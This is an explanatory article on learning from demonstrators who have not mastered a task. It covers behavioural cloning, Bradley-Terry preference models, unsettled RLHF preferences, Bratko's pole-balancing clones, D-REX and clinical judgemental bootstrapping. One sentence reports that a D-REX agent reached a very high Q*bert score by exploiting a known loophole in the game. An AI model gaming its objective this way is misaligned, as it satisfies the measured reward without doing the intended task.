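# Learning human judgements from demonstrations and comparisons when the demonstrator has not mastered the task

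## What a system learns from a person, and three ways the person can be unsettled

Learning from human judgement is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from people's actions and choices, instead of from a goal that a programmer has written down. Engineers use it when the goal is hard to put into a formula. Most people can recognise a good summary, and many can drive a car, without being able to state a rule for either. The demonstrator is the person, or sometimes another model, whose actions, ratings or choices the system learns from. Researchers designed most of the methods for demonstrators who have mastered the task, meaning that they reliably choose what best serves their own goal in it. Many real demonstrators have not mastered the task. Some are novices, some are still finding out what they want, and some are answering questions on which they have no view.

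### Actions, ratings and comparisons

A record of actions pairs each situation the person was in with what they did. The most direct way to use it is behavioural cloning, which learns a mapping from situations to actions (a policy). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents this as ordinary supervised learning, in which training adjusts the policy to minimise the average difference between its actions and the recorded ones. The textbook also states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally. The training procedure does not check whether the recorded actions were good.

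An analyst can also turn the same record into rules such as "if time is short, move fast". In a fuzzy rule, the condition can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, such as 0.7. Rules are easier to read than a neural network, but they summarise the same behaviour, including the mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambitious and tries to infer the goal that would explain the behaviour. This goal is expressed as a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a score for how good it is. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who shows a system some routes through a city. A clone reproduces the turns, whereas a system that has recovered what the expert cares about in a route can plan a journey nobody demonstrated. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, however, including one that scores all routes equally. *A Survey of Imitation Learning*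 (2023) describes a family of methods that address this by choosing the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin. This only makes sense if the demonstrated behaviour was the best available, which the survey lists among the method's assumptions.

Ratings are numbers on a scale, such as a clinician's estimate of how ill a patient is or a user's score out of 100 for a chatbot's reply. A system usually learns from them by regression, which predicts the number from the features of the case. The resulting model of the rater's judgement can serve as a reward function or stand in for the rater.

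In a pairwise comparison, the person only says which of two options is better. People often find this much easier than giving a calibrated score, and it works where there is no right answer to look up. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied comparisons to behaviour. A human overseer compares short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the agent is trained to produce behaviour the overseer prefers, using as few comparisons as possible. Developers use the same method to train language models on human feedback, with written answers in place of behaviour.

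### From choices to values

To get from what a person chose to what they value, a system needs some account of how values produce choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one account covers most kinds of data. They treat every piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set has two members and the person sees both. In a demonstration the set contains everything the person could have done instead, and nobody lists it. The probability of choosing option c is then

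P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the value of the option and the sum runs over all the options in the set. This is the Boltzmann choice model. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, at β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. In between, suppose that two options differ in value by 1. A person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

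For two options with values a and b the formula simplifies. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β · a) leaves 1/(1 + exp(−β(a − b))), and setting β = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Inverting the formula turns a choice frequency into a value gap: a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)). Only the gap is meaningful, because adding the same constant to both values doesn't change P. The choices also can't separate the size of the gap from β. Someone whose values are twice as far apart but whose β is half as large chooses with the same probabilities, so a small fitted gap may mean that the options are nearly equal or that the person was careless. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the system then mistakes the person's slips for preferences.

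Both formulas assume fixed values plus random error. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that, when many people supply the comparisons, this means treating all annotators as identical and every comparison as an independent draw from the same distribution. Some variants multiply the value gap by a reliability score for each annotator. This helps with careless annotators, but a positive multiplier changes only the size of the gap, so everyone is still assumed to share one underlying ranking. Lambert adds that the mathematics of reward comes from control engineering, where a given situation and action always earn the same reward, while people's preferences drift, possibly even while labelling one long batch.

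Random errors vary from one occasion to the next, so averaging removes them. If a driver takes a wrong turn at a junction one time in ten, a thousand recorded trips will show clearly which turn was right. A systematic error recurs whenever the situation does. A driver who wrongly believes that a street is closed will avoid it on all thousand trips, and a system that infers goals from the record will conclude that the driver dislikes the street. More data will strengthen this conclusion. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if the choice model cannot explain people's behaviour even when their reward is known, behaviour alone will not reveal the correct reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, however, reports that a β fitted to the person can approximate many known biases. A lower β makes the system rely less on biased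 demonstrations, but it does not identify the bias.

Sometimes people's choices don't come from any set of fixed values, but the fit returns one anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the procedure then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed frequencies. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which looks like indifference even though nobody expressed it.

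### Missing skill, missing self-knowledge, missing views

A demonstrator may know the goal but lack the skill to reach it. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, mention a person guiding a robot, who gets quicker as they come to understand how it moves. The person's goal stays the same, but their actions are a poor guide to it. A novice may make random errors and may also make consistent ones because they misunderstand how the robot works. In tasks like this, an observer can often check success without relying on the demonstrator's judgement, for example by seeing whether the robot reached the target, and can therefore measure how far the person falls short.

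A person may instead still be discovering what they value. In Giles and Chan's example, the user of a recommender system does not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. Picking a song takes no skill, so the early choices faithfully express what the person expected to like, but that expectation was wrong. A system that pools the whole record mixes choices made before and after the person learned what they like. If tastes settle, the later choices deserve more weight, but the only check on whether they have settled is the person's own later opinion.

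Some people have no settled judgement to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1964 study of public opinion by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a modern dataset of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and asking that person again is unlikely to reveal a stable preference.

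Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from the milder case in which a person constructs a judgement on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. They accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. Constructed judgements become a problem when the context pushes people towards one answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing only the wording of the question could shift the preferences people expressed, although the size of the effect depended on the task and on the preference model. When every annotator sees the same wording, its influence is a systematic error that averaging their answers does not remove.

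The term "unsettled preference" covers a preference that the person does not yet know, that changes as they learn, or that changes with how somebody asks about it. It excludes the clumsy robot operator, whose preference is settled. In practice the conditions overlap. For example, a person new to a game may both play it badly and be unsure what they want from it.

### What a 60% majority can mean

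Suppose people chose A over B in 60% of many comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives a value gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, a mild preference for A. That figure can arise in at least four different ways.

| Who gave the answers | Fitted gap | Actual state of affairs | How often the same person, asked twice, gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a weak, stable preference | 0.41 | Gap of 0.41 | 48% |
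| One learner who chose A 40% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second | 0.41 | Gap of −0.41 at first, 1.39 at the end | 40% if asked twice in a row, 56% if asked once in each half |
| 60 people who always choose A and 40 who always choose B | 0.41 | Two firm and opposite camps | 0% |
| 20 people who always choose A and 80 with no view, who guess | 0.41 | A preference in one person out of five | 40% |

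The fitted number is correct only for the person with the weak preference. The learner starts out leaning towards B and ends up with a gap more than three times as large as the fitted one. In the divided group, no finite gap describes any single member, because each member always chooses the same way and the model gives a probability of 100% only when the difference in value is infinite. In the last group, four people in five have no gap to measure.

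The sensible response also differs between these cases. When the preference is weak, a system can average the answers. It should discard the learner's early answers, offer the two camps different things, and either ask the people who were guessing a better question or leave the matter open. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices cannot guide this decision, because they determine only the average lean. With a 60% majority, the share of people who have no view could be anything from zero to 80%. Any test that uses only the choices, however large the sample, must, for some pair of these populations, be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

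Better questions can distinguish these cases. If the interface offers a "no preference" button, the 80 guessers can press it. Asking each person the same question twice reveals the two camps, because their members never contradict themselves, while two answers drawn at random from the pooled record disagree 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the two measures together separate a weak preference, a lasting split and an absence of views. Their proofs assume that undecided people are equally likely to pick either option and that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent would therefore appear to have a firm opinion. The experiments use only synthetic data built to match the theorems. The model also assumes that each person's leanings are stable, so it doesn't cover the learner. As the table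 shows, a learner asked twice in a row contradicts themselves exactly as often as the group of guessers does. Recording the date of each answer would make it possible to tell the two apart.

Ratings and comparisons from the same people lose different information. Suppose the 60 supporters of A rate it 5 points above B on a 100-point scale, and the 40 supporters of B rate it 30 points above A. B's average rating is 9 points higher, but A wins 60 of the 100 comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that regression on ratings converges on the average value of each option, while a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by how often they beat the others, regardless of how much each win matters to the chooser. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off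 families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which seriously harms the few who need it. Ratings would reflect that harm if everyone used the scale in the same way, which is itself a strong assumption.

A system can learn well from a flawed record. Averaging may remove a novice's fumbles, and changes in a learner's behaviour may reveal the goal. We therefore need to know which of the three conditions (no skill yet, no settled taste yet, no view at all) makes learning fail, and under which assumptions about the person's errors. The easiest case to start with is a task that has a fixed goal and obvious right answers, demonstrated by someone who is bad at it.

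## Students balancing an unseen pole: copies that outperform the person copied

Balancing a pole on a moving cart is a standard exercise in control engineering. The pole is hinged to the top of the cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right along a short track to keep the pole from falling. Success is easy to check because anyone can see whether the pole is still up. In the 1990s Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, gave the exercise to people who did not know what they were controlling.

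### Eight students and four bars

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes eight students who saw only four bars on a screen, marked A to D. The bars showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed of rotation, but nobody told the students this. The cart started 2 metres from the middle of the track, and the students had to bring it to the middle and hold it there for two seconds. They could only choose whether a constant force of 10 newtons pushed left or right. A trial failed if the cart went more than 2.4 metres from the middle, the pole tilted more than 45 degrees, or 15 simulated seconds ran out. The simulator ran at an eighth of normal speed, so a trial could last two minutes. Each student had 150 trials.

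Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to turn their skill into a computer program that took the four bars as input and returned a push. They wrote several programs, typically about 30 lines long, and revised them for about a week. None completed the task. The last version brought the cart to the middle and then dropped the pole while trying to slow down. According to control theory, a working controller can fit on a single line that pushes one way when a suitable weighted sum of the four variables is positive and the other way when it is negative.

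The students thought some of their decisions were unconscious reflexes. They also said they had paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in the same direction, which their program could not do because it received only the current values. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) calls skills like this, which people perform without thinking, "sub-cognitive". Crane operators in an earlier study by Tanja Urbančič and Bratko had the same difficulty explaining their decisions. One advised changing the force "a little before the next minimum" of a swing, which would help a human trainee but is too vague to program.

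### From a recording to a controller

One of the two students, Andrej Zalar, later built working controllers from recordings of his own play. He used behavioural cloning, a term Bratko credits to the British AI researcher Donald Michie.

The first step is to convert the recording into pairs of states and actions by sampling it at regular intervals. Zalar took ten simulated seconds from each of two recordings and got 999 pairs, or about 50 per second. The learning program treats each pair as a separate example and ignores their order. In theory this loses nothing, because the correct push depends only on the current state. Bratko doubts that it suits human behaviour, since a person pursues one goal for a while and then switches to another, and the four state variables don't include the current goal.

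Next, a program builds a decision tree from the pairs. It divides the examples into groups with similar actions, using a yes-or-no question about one variable, such as whether the cart is left of a certain point. It then divides each group in the same way. At the end of each branch, called a leaf, it stores an action or a formula for calculating one.

A tree that keeps dividing will eventually reproduce every mistake in the recording. If Zalar pushed right nine times in nearly the same state and left once, the program can usually find a tiny difference to give the odd case its own branch. Pruning removes such branches, so the leaf follows the general pattern. Zalar had to prune heavily because his recordings contained many small inconsistencies. One of his successful trees had only two questions left, both about the cart's position, and each of its three leaves held a weighted sum of the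 four variables.

The comparison with the failed programs is not quite fair, because Zalar had better information when he made the recordings than when he wrote programs by hand. By then he knew that the system was a pole on a cart, he could watch an animation of it, and he was no longer as puzzled as in his first trials. He started one recording from each side of the track and tried to control the cart cleanly, as if teaching a beginner. Bratko writes that the resulting controller performs "rather well" but gives no score comparing it with Zalar.

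The clone also behaved differently from Zalar. He usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight samples, whereas the clone changed direction almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times as frequently as he did. Its movements looked more like those of the one-line controller from control theory. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the pole to stay up, but it makes the clone a poor description of Zalar's skill.

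### Why pruning can improve on the person

A clone sometimes performs better than the person it was trained on, which researchers call the clean-up effect. Bratko reports seeing it "occasionally" in every domain tried, including flying and crane driving. In 2001, Urbančič also described reconstructed skills with "similar or even improved performance".

The flight experiments suggest how a copy can outperform the person copied. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes three people who each flew the same route 30 times in a simulator, producing about 90,000 recorded control actions. The researchers divided the route into seven stages and built a separate decision tree for each control in each stage. They also shifted the records in time, because a pilot reacts to what the aircraft was doing a moment earlier. The records contained many unnecessary actions, because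 the pilots were inconsistent or had to correct for lapses of attention. Pruning the trees apparently removed these actions, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly.

The statistics are those of a majority vote. Suppose that a recording contains nine independent examples of the same situation, that only two actions are possible, and that the person picks the wrong one with probability 0.3. A leaf that stores the most common action is wrong only if at least five of the nine examples are wrong:

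P(majority wrong) = Σ C(9, k) · 0.3^k · 0.7^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of nine. The result is about 10%, a third of the person's own error rate. With 25 examples it falls to about 2%. If the person is wrong with probability 0.7, the same calculation gives a 90% chance that the majority is wrong, and 25 examples raise this to 98%. Averaging therefore helps in situations where the person is usually right and does harm where they are usually wrong. It cannot help at all in states where everyone fails.

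In this calculation, a person may err in any situation, but only some of the time, while a clone always repeats the action in its leaf. With nine examples per situation, the clone is therefore always right in about 90% of situations and always wrong in the rest. If a task requires ten correct decisions in ten different situations, the person gets all ten right in about 3% of attempts. A clone has about a 35% chance of having no wrong leaf for those situations, in which case it succeeds every time. Otherwise it fails every time.

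Researchers could detect the bad clones because they had a simulator to test them in. Bain and Sammut increased the pruning until the autopilot could no longer fly the aircraft, then kept the smallest tree that still worked. Zalar also found his controllers by trying different settings. Some of the improvement over the human may therefore come from this selection, which requires a check on success that the demonstrator does not supply.

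An inconsistency may also be part of the skill. To describe Zalar's strategy more faithfully, Bratko replaced the exact measurements with their signs, so that the pole was either leaning left or leaning right, and added the direction of the previous push. A tree built from 400 of these records showed that Zalar let the pole swing back and forth about the vertical. One leaf covered moments when he had been pushing left and the pole was leaning left (or exactly upright) but rotating back to the right. He kept pushing left in 62 of the leaf's 97 records and switched to pushing right in the other 35. A majority vote would discard those 35 switches as noise.

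Experiments with the simulator suggested that switching the force at different angles on the two sides makes the swing lopsided and the cart drift in one direction, so Zalar could have steered the cart through the timing of his switches. Although the task was to bring the cart to the middle, the tree did not use the cart's position or speed, because pruning had removed both as irregular influences. Bratko experimented to find suitable switching angles and rules for when to speed up the cart. The finished controller looked much more like Zalar's own play and coped well with changes to the task, but part of it came from Bratko.

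Combining several people raises a similar problem. Bain and Sammut built a separate autopilot for each pilot because one may hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. Either method works, but mixing actions from both may not. The vote removes errors only if the examples are attempts to follow the same method.

Researchers sometimes want a clone to keep the person's errors. In *Modelling of Novices' Control Skills With Machine Learning* (1999), Morales and Pain cloned novices balancing a pole, for use in learner modelling, in which teaching software tracks what a student can and cannot do. They tested how well each model predicted its novice's behaviour and how specific it was to that person. They also had the models control the pole and compared them with the novices on how long they kept control, how stable they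 were and the conditions in which they failed. A clone without the novice's errors would match the novice poorly when controlling the pole. If a student always reacts too late, the teacher needs a model that does the same, because one that balances the pole perfectly would hide the problem.

### Brittle clones

The researchers who reported the clean-up effect also reported that most clones didn't work. Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, wrote that "typically well below 50%" of the controllers produced were successful. Small changes to the task could also break a clone that had worked. Bain and Sammut found that a clone could fail completely in a situation outside the range of its training examples.

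This is partly because the clone's own actions determine which situations it meets. A slightly wrong push may move the cart to a state the demonstrator never reached, where the tree has no relevant examples. The tree still returns an action, but that action may take the cart even further from the states the demonstrator reached. A careful demonstration can make this worse, because someone who never lets the pole tilt far never shows how to recover it.

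Suc and Bratko's remedy was to learn first the course the operator was trying to follow and then, separately, how the system responds to each force. Their example was a simulated container crane, in which a trolley carries a load on a rope from the shore to a ship, and the load must not be swinging when it arrives. The recordings came from six students who had learned to operate the crane.

A program searched the recordings for equations that related the trolley's speed to the other variables. In the best one, the speed rises until the trolley is a little under halfway and then falls. The speed also rises with the rope's angle, which damps the swing. A second equation gave the length of the rope. To predict the effects of a force, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to the most similar recorded states. At each moment, the controller chose the forces predicted to bring the speed and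 rope length closest to the values given by the equations.

This controller finished the task faster than the recording it had learned from, which came from the fastest of the six students. Direct clones had worked much better when they copied slow, cautious operators, because trees could not reproduce the timing that fast operators used to control a large swing. The rope equation ended at a length of 30.7 instead of the target of 32, so the researchers added 1.3 by hand. They could do this because they knew the target and the equation was short enough to read.

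The separation makes a novice's mistakes less harmful. A wrong push is a bad example to copy, but it shows how the cart responds just as well as a correct push does. Only the desired course depends on the demonstrator's skill. Suc and Bratko (2000), in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, report that dividing the problem has usually worked better than direct cloning, and give a plausible explanation based on an analysis of the learner's errors. Camacho (1998), in *Inducing Models of Human Control Skills*, reports a considerable gain in robustness from a different model of the operator, called incremental correction.

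Another approach uses knowledge that people can put into words. Bain and Sammut describe a method by Stirling in which an expert rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affects each goal. A program uses the ratings to plan for many combinations of errors and broken controls, and condenses the plans into a decision tree. The method successfully controlled a simulated steel mill. The expert has to understand which control affects what, but doesn't have to explain a reflex. The eight students with their four unlabelled bars lacked this understanding at first.

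### Methods that expect an imperfect demonstrator

Later researchers designed methods specifically to outperform the demonstrator. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) argue that a plain clone usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average, and at best slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are spread roughly at random. Their results support this. Across nine simulated robot tasks and video games, clones beat the demonstrator's average score in three and fell short in six.

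The method, D-REX, deliberately makes the clone worse to produce behaviour of varying quality. It replaces a fraction of the clone's actions with random ones, records what happens, and repeats this with larger fractions until the behaviour is completely random. It then ranks the recordings without human judgements, on the assumption that less noise means better behaviour. A neural network learns a reward function that fits this ranking, using a pairwise formula like that of the Bradley-Terry model. Anything that becomes rarer as noise increases gets a higher reward. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a new agent to maximise this reward, even if that means acting in ways the demonstrator never did.

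The paper gives a condition under which the new agent is certain to do better. The demonstrator's total reward must fall short of the best possible by more than

ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

Here ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the new agent's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour in the features that determine the reward. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later. With γ = 0.99 the second term is 200 times ‖ε‖, so even an error of 0.01 means the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed 2. Weak demonstrators leave more room for improvement, but it may be harder to learn an accurate reward from them.

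D-REX beat the demonstrator's best performance in eight of the nine tasks. In one, a simulated running robot, the score rose from 188 to 973. In Pong the new agent did worse than the demonstrator's average, and in Q\*bert it got its very high score by exploiting a known loophole in the game. These figures are for the best of three training runs. The demonstrators were software agents whose training the researchers had stopped early, so the experiments do not show how well the method works given the habits of human novices.

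D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is trying to achieve the true goal, performs better than chance, and gets worse when noise is added. A novice can meet these conditions and still mislead it. For example, a player might always pause for no reason before jumping. Random actions interrupt the pause, so it becomes rarer as noise increases. Because D-REX ranks less noisy play higher, the learned reward will tend to favour pausing, just as it would favour a skill that noise disrupts.

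Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, base their view of the demonstrator on Herbert Simon's theory that people facing a hard task satisfice, meaning they settle for a result they find acceptable. A novice steering a simulated lunar lander may be happy with a slow, jerky landing as long as it doesn't crash. Because this standard may rise with experience or fall with fatigue, the method looks for behaviour that would satisfy the demonstrator wherever the standard lies, rather than trying to learn the standard.

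To do this, the researchers list costs that can be read from the simulator, such as the lander's distance from the pad and its tilt. For each cost k they compare the copy with a demonstration by computing

max(0, α_k · (copy's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1),

where α_k sets the margin by which the copy should win. Suppose α_k is 2 and the demonstration ended 1 metre from the pad. A copy that ends 0.8 metres away gets a penalty of 0.6, because it is better but not by enough. At 0.5 metres or less the penalty is zero. Training reduces the total penalty, so demonstrations that the copy already beats comfortably stop influencing it. If the copy is better on every cost, the demonstrator should accept it however much weight they give to each one.

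This guarantee holds only if the list includes everything the demonstrator cares about and correctly records whether more or less of each is better. In return, the demonstrator can be inconsistent and change standards between attempts. The researchers tested the method on non-experts playing lunar lander with a game controller. The players averaged 173 points, with a standard deviation of 118, and their copy averaged 193, with a standard deviation of 5, although the best human attempt reached 303. Plain clones of the same players scored −75, far below the players themselves. Four other versions of the satisficing method also scored below the players, between −487 and 6, which makes the success hard to generalise.

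With several demonstrators, the differences between them become useful. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each person's record as a mixture of good and bad actions in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to predict which person produced each action, and use its predictions to estimate how skilled each person is and how likely each action is to be good. In one simulated test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour came from the best policy, so a majority vote would fail, but the resulting agent performed about as well as methods trained only on the good examples.

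The method requires demonstrators of differing skill who mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. If they were all equally skilled novices, the classifier could not separate the two kinds of action. Even when skill varies, the classifier can only sort the actions into two groups, without identifying which group is good. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to label a few examples, and report that a single label can be enough.

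## Clinicians replaced by models of their own judgements

About twenty years before Bratko's students balanced their pole, psychologists found a version of the clean-up effect in professional judgement. They fitted a statistical model to a person's past judgements and found that the model was often more accurate than the person. Replacing the person with such a model is known as judgemental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called the bootstrap.

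Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, proposed replacing clinicians with models of their own judgements for decisions whose outcomes nobody has recorded reliably. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. If the centre knew what had happened to past callers, it could fit a formula to those outcomes instead of to the psychologist's ratings. Without that information, it has only the ratings, which vary with the psychologist's boredom, fatigue and illness, so the same case can get different ratings on different days. Goldberg asked whether a model could remove this variation while keeping the knowledge behind the ratings.

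### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

To find out, he needed a task with known answers. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each profile had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored by comparing a patient's answers with those of people with known disorders. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

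For each clinician, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that clinician's ratings. This step did not use the diagnoses. He then measured how strongly the clinician's ratings and the predictions of this linear model each correlated with the true diagnosis, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

The clinicians averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. The model did better than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases, and the difference rounded to zero in three of the other four. Goldberg also tested the models on patients whose profiles had not been used to fit them. Models fitted to half of the profiles did better than the clinicians in 86% of the comparisons on the other half, and models fitted to only 86 profiles still did better in 72%.

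However, the improvement was small. Based on the squared correlations, the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in diagnoses and the models for about 10%. A simple formula that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached a correlation of 0.44, better than the best clinician (0.39) and the best model (0.43). Using outcomes, where they are available, therefore makes more sense than modelling a person.

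### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. A person cannot see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, such as test scores. The lens model equation, in the form Goldberg used, splits the accuracy of a person's judgements into parts:

r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²).

- r is the correlation between the person's judgements and the true outcomes.
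- Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
- Rs measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the person's judgements.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two weighted sums. It is high if the person weights the cues in nearly the best way.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the person makes good use of something that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

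The derivation splits the outcomes and the judgements each into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. In a regression the remainders do not correlate with the cues, so r comes only from the correlation between the two weighted sums and the correlation between the two remainders. If the outcomes and judgements both have a standard deviation of 1, their weighted sums have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and their remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Multiplying the two standard deviations in each pair by the pair's correlation, G for the weighted sums and C for the remainders, and adding the two products gives the equation.

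The model of the judge is a weighted sum with no residual, so its Rs is 1, the term containing C is zero, and its accuracy is G · Re.

Suppose that Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0. A judge with G = 0.8 has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34, and the model of that judge has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A judge with G = 0.1 has an accuracy of 0.04, and the model has 0.06. Each model is more accurate than its judge by the same factor, 1/0.7, because it removes the judge's inconsistency. It keeps the judge's weighting of the cues, so the model of the second judge is still nearly useless. If a judge's weights point the wrong way, so that G is negative, the model is less accurate than the judge. With G = −0.5, the judge's accuracy is −0.21 and the model's is −0.30.

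The model can also do worse than the judge, because it leaves out any knowledge the judge has that a weighted sum cannot express. In the first example, the judge would do better than the model if C were above 0.25. In the second, a C of just over 0.03 would be enough.

Both effects appear in Goldberg's data. His clinicians had average values of G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. According to the equation, fitting a model gained about 0.07 by making the weighting consistent and lost about 0.05 by discarding the rest, a net gain close to the one he observed. In one group of 181 patients, where C averaged 0.19, the loss was larger than the gain, and the clinicians scored 0.20 against 0.13 for their models.

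Systematic error may also contribute to Goldberg's result, although *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes noise in human judgement as the only plausible explanation. In the equation, a clinician who always reads meaning into a certain combination of scores has an Rs below 1, even if they would rate the same profile identically every time. If the combination is diagnostically worthless, the regression improves on the clinician by removing a systematic error. This is a real possibility here, because many MMPI users believed such combinations mattered a great deal. Having each clinician rate some profiles twice would show how much of the variation was random.

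Averaging the clinicians' ratings worked better than modelling them. The mean rating of all 29 clinicians correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a model of this mean rating correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the scatter, raising Rs from 0.77 to 0.89, so the model had little left to remove, and it still lost the useful part of the ratings that it didn't capture. The drawback of averaging is that every clinician has to rate every case. Goldberg also quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of their judgements will weight it wrongly too.

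### Arbitrary weights do as well

Goldberg's comparison shows that a model of a judge can outperform the judge, but the model's advantage could come from its consistency, which any formula has, rather than from the judge's weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, therefore compared such models with formulas whose weights did not come from an expert.

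He and Corrigan rescaled the cues in five data sets to comparable units. They decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against the outcome, then drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times for each data set. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table lists the average correlations with the true outcome.

| What people predicted | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
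|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

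The models scored higher than the people in every row, but higher than random weights in only two rows and lower than equal weights in all of them. The admissions committee in the fourth row did particularly badly, although its own score of 0.19 comes from only 23 students. G is a formula's score divided by the best possible score. The model of the committee has a G of 0.46, compared with 0.72 for random weights. This may be partly because the random formulas always had the signs that the researchers thought were right, whereas a regression on people's judgements can reproduce a wrong sign.

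Exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to be highly correlated. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues are positively correlated, the correlation between the sums is even higher. Someone who knows only which cues matter and in which direction can therefore come fairly close to the best formula.

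Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and reading cues but bad at combining them. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, and some of the correlations had the wrong sign. A regression on the features that the same doctors had scored did predict survival, but a model of their overall ratings would probably have failed, as in the example with G = 0.1.

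A good score for a model of a novice is therefore weak evidence that the novice had any skill. An analyst should first check whether the model beats one with equal weights, which requires no demonstrations. The result applies only when higher values of a cue always predict a higher outcome, or always a lower one, whatever the values of the other cues. Someone also has to supply the direction for each cue, which Dawes says human experts know.

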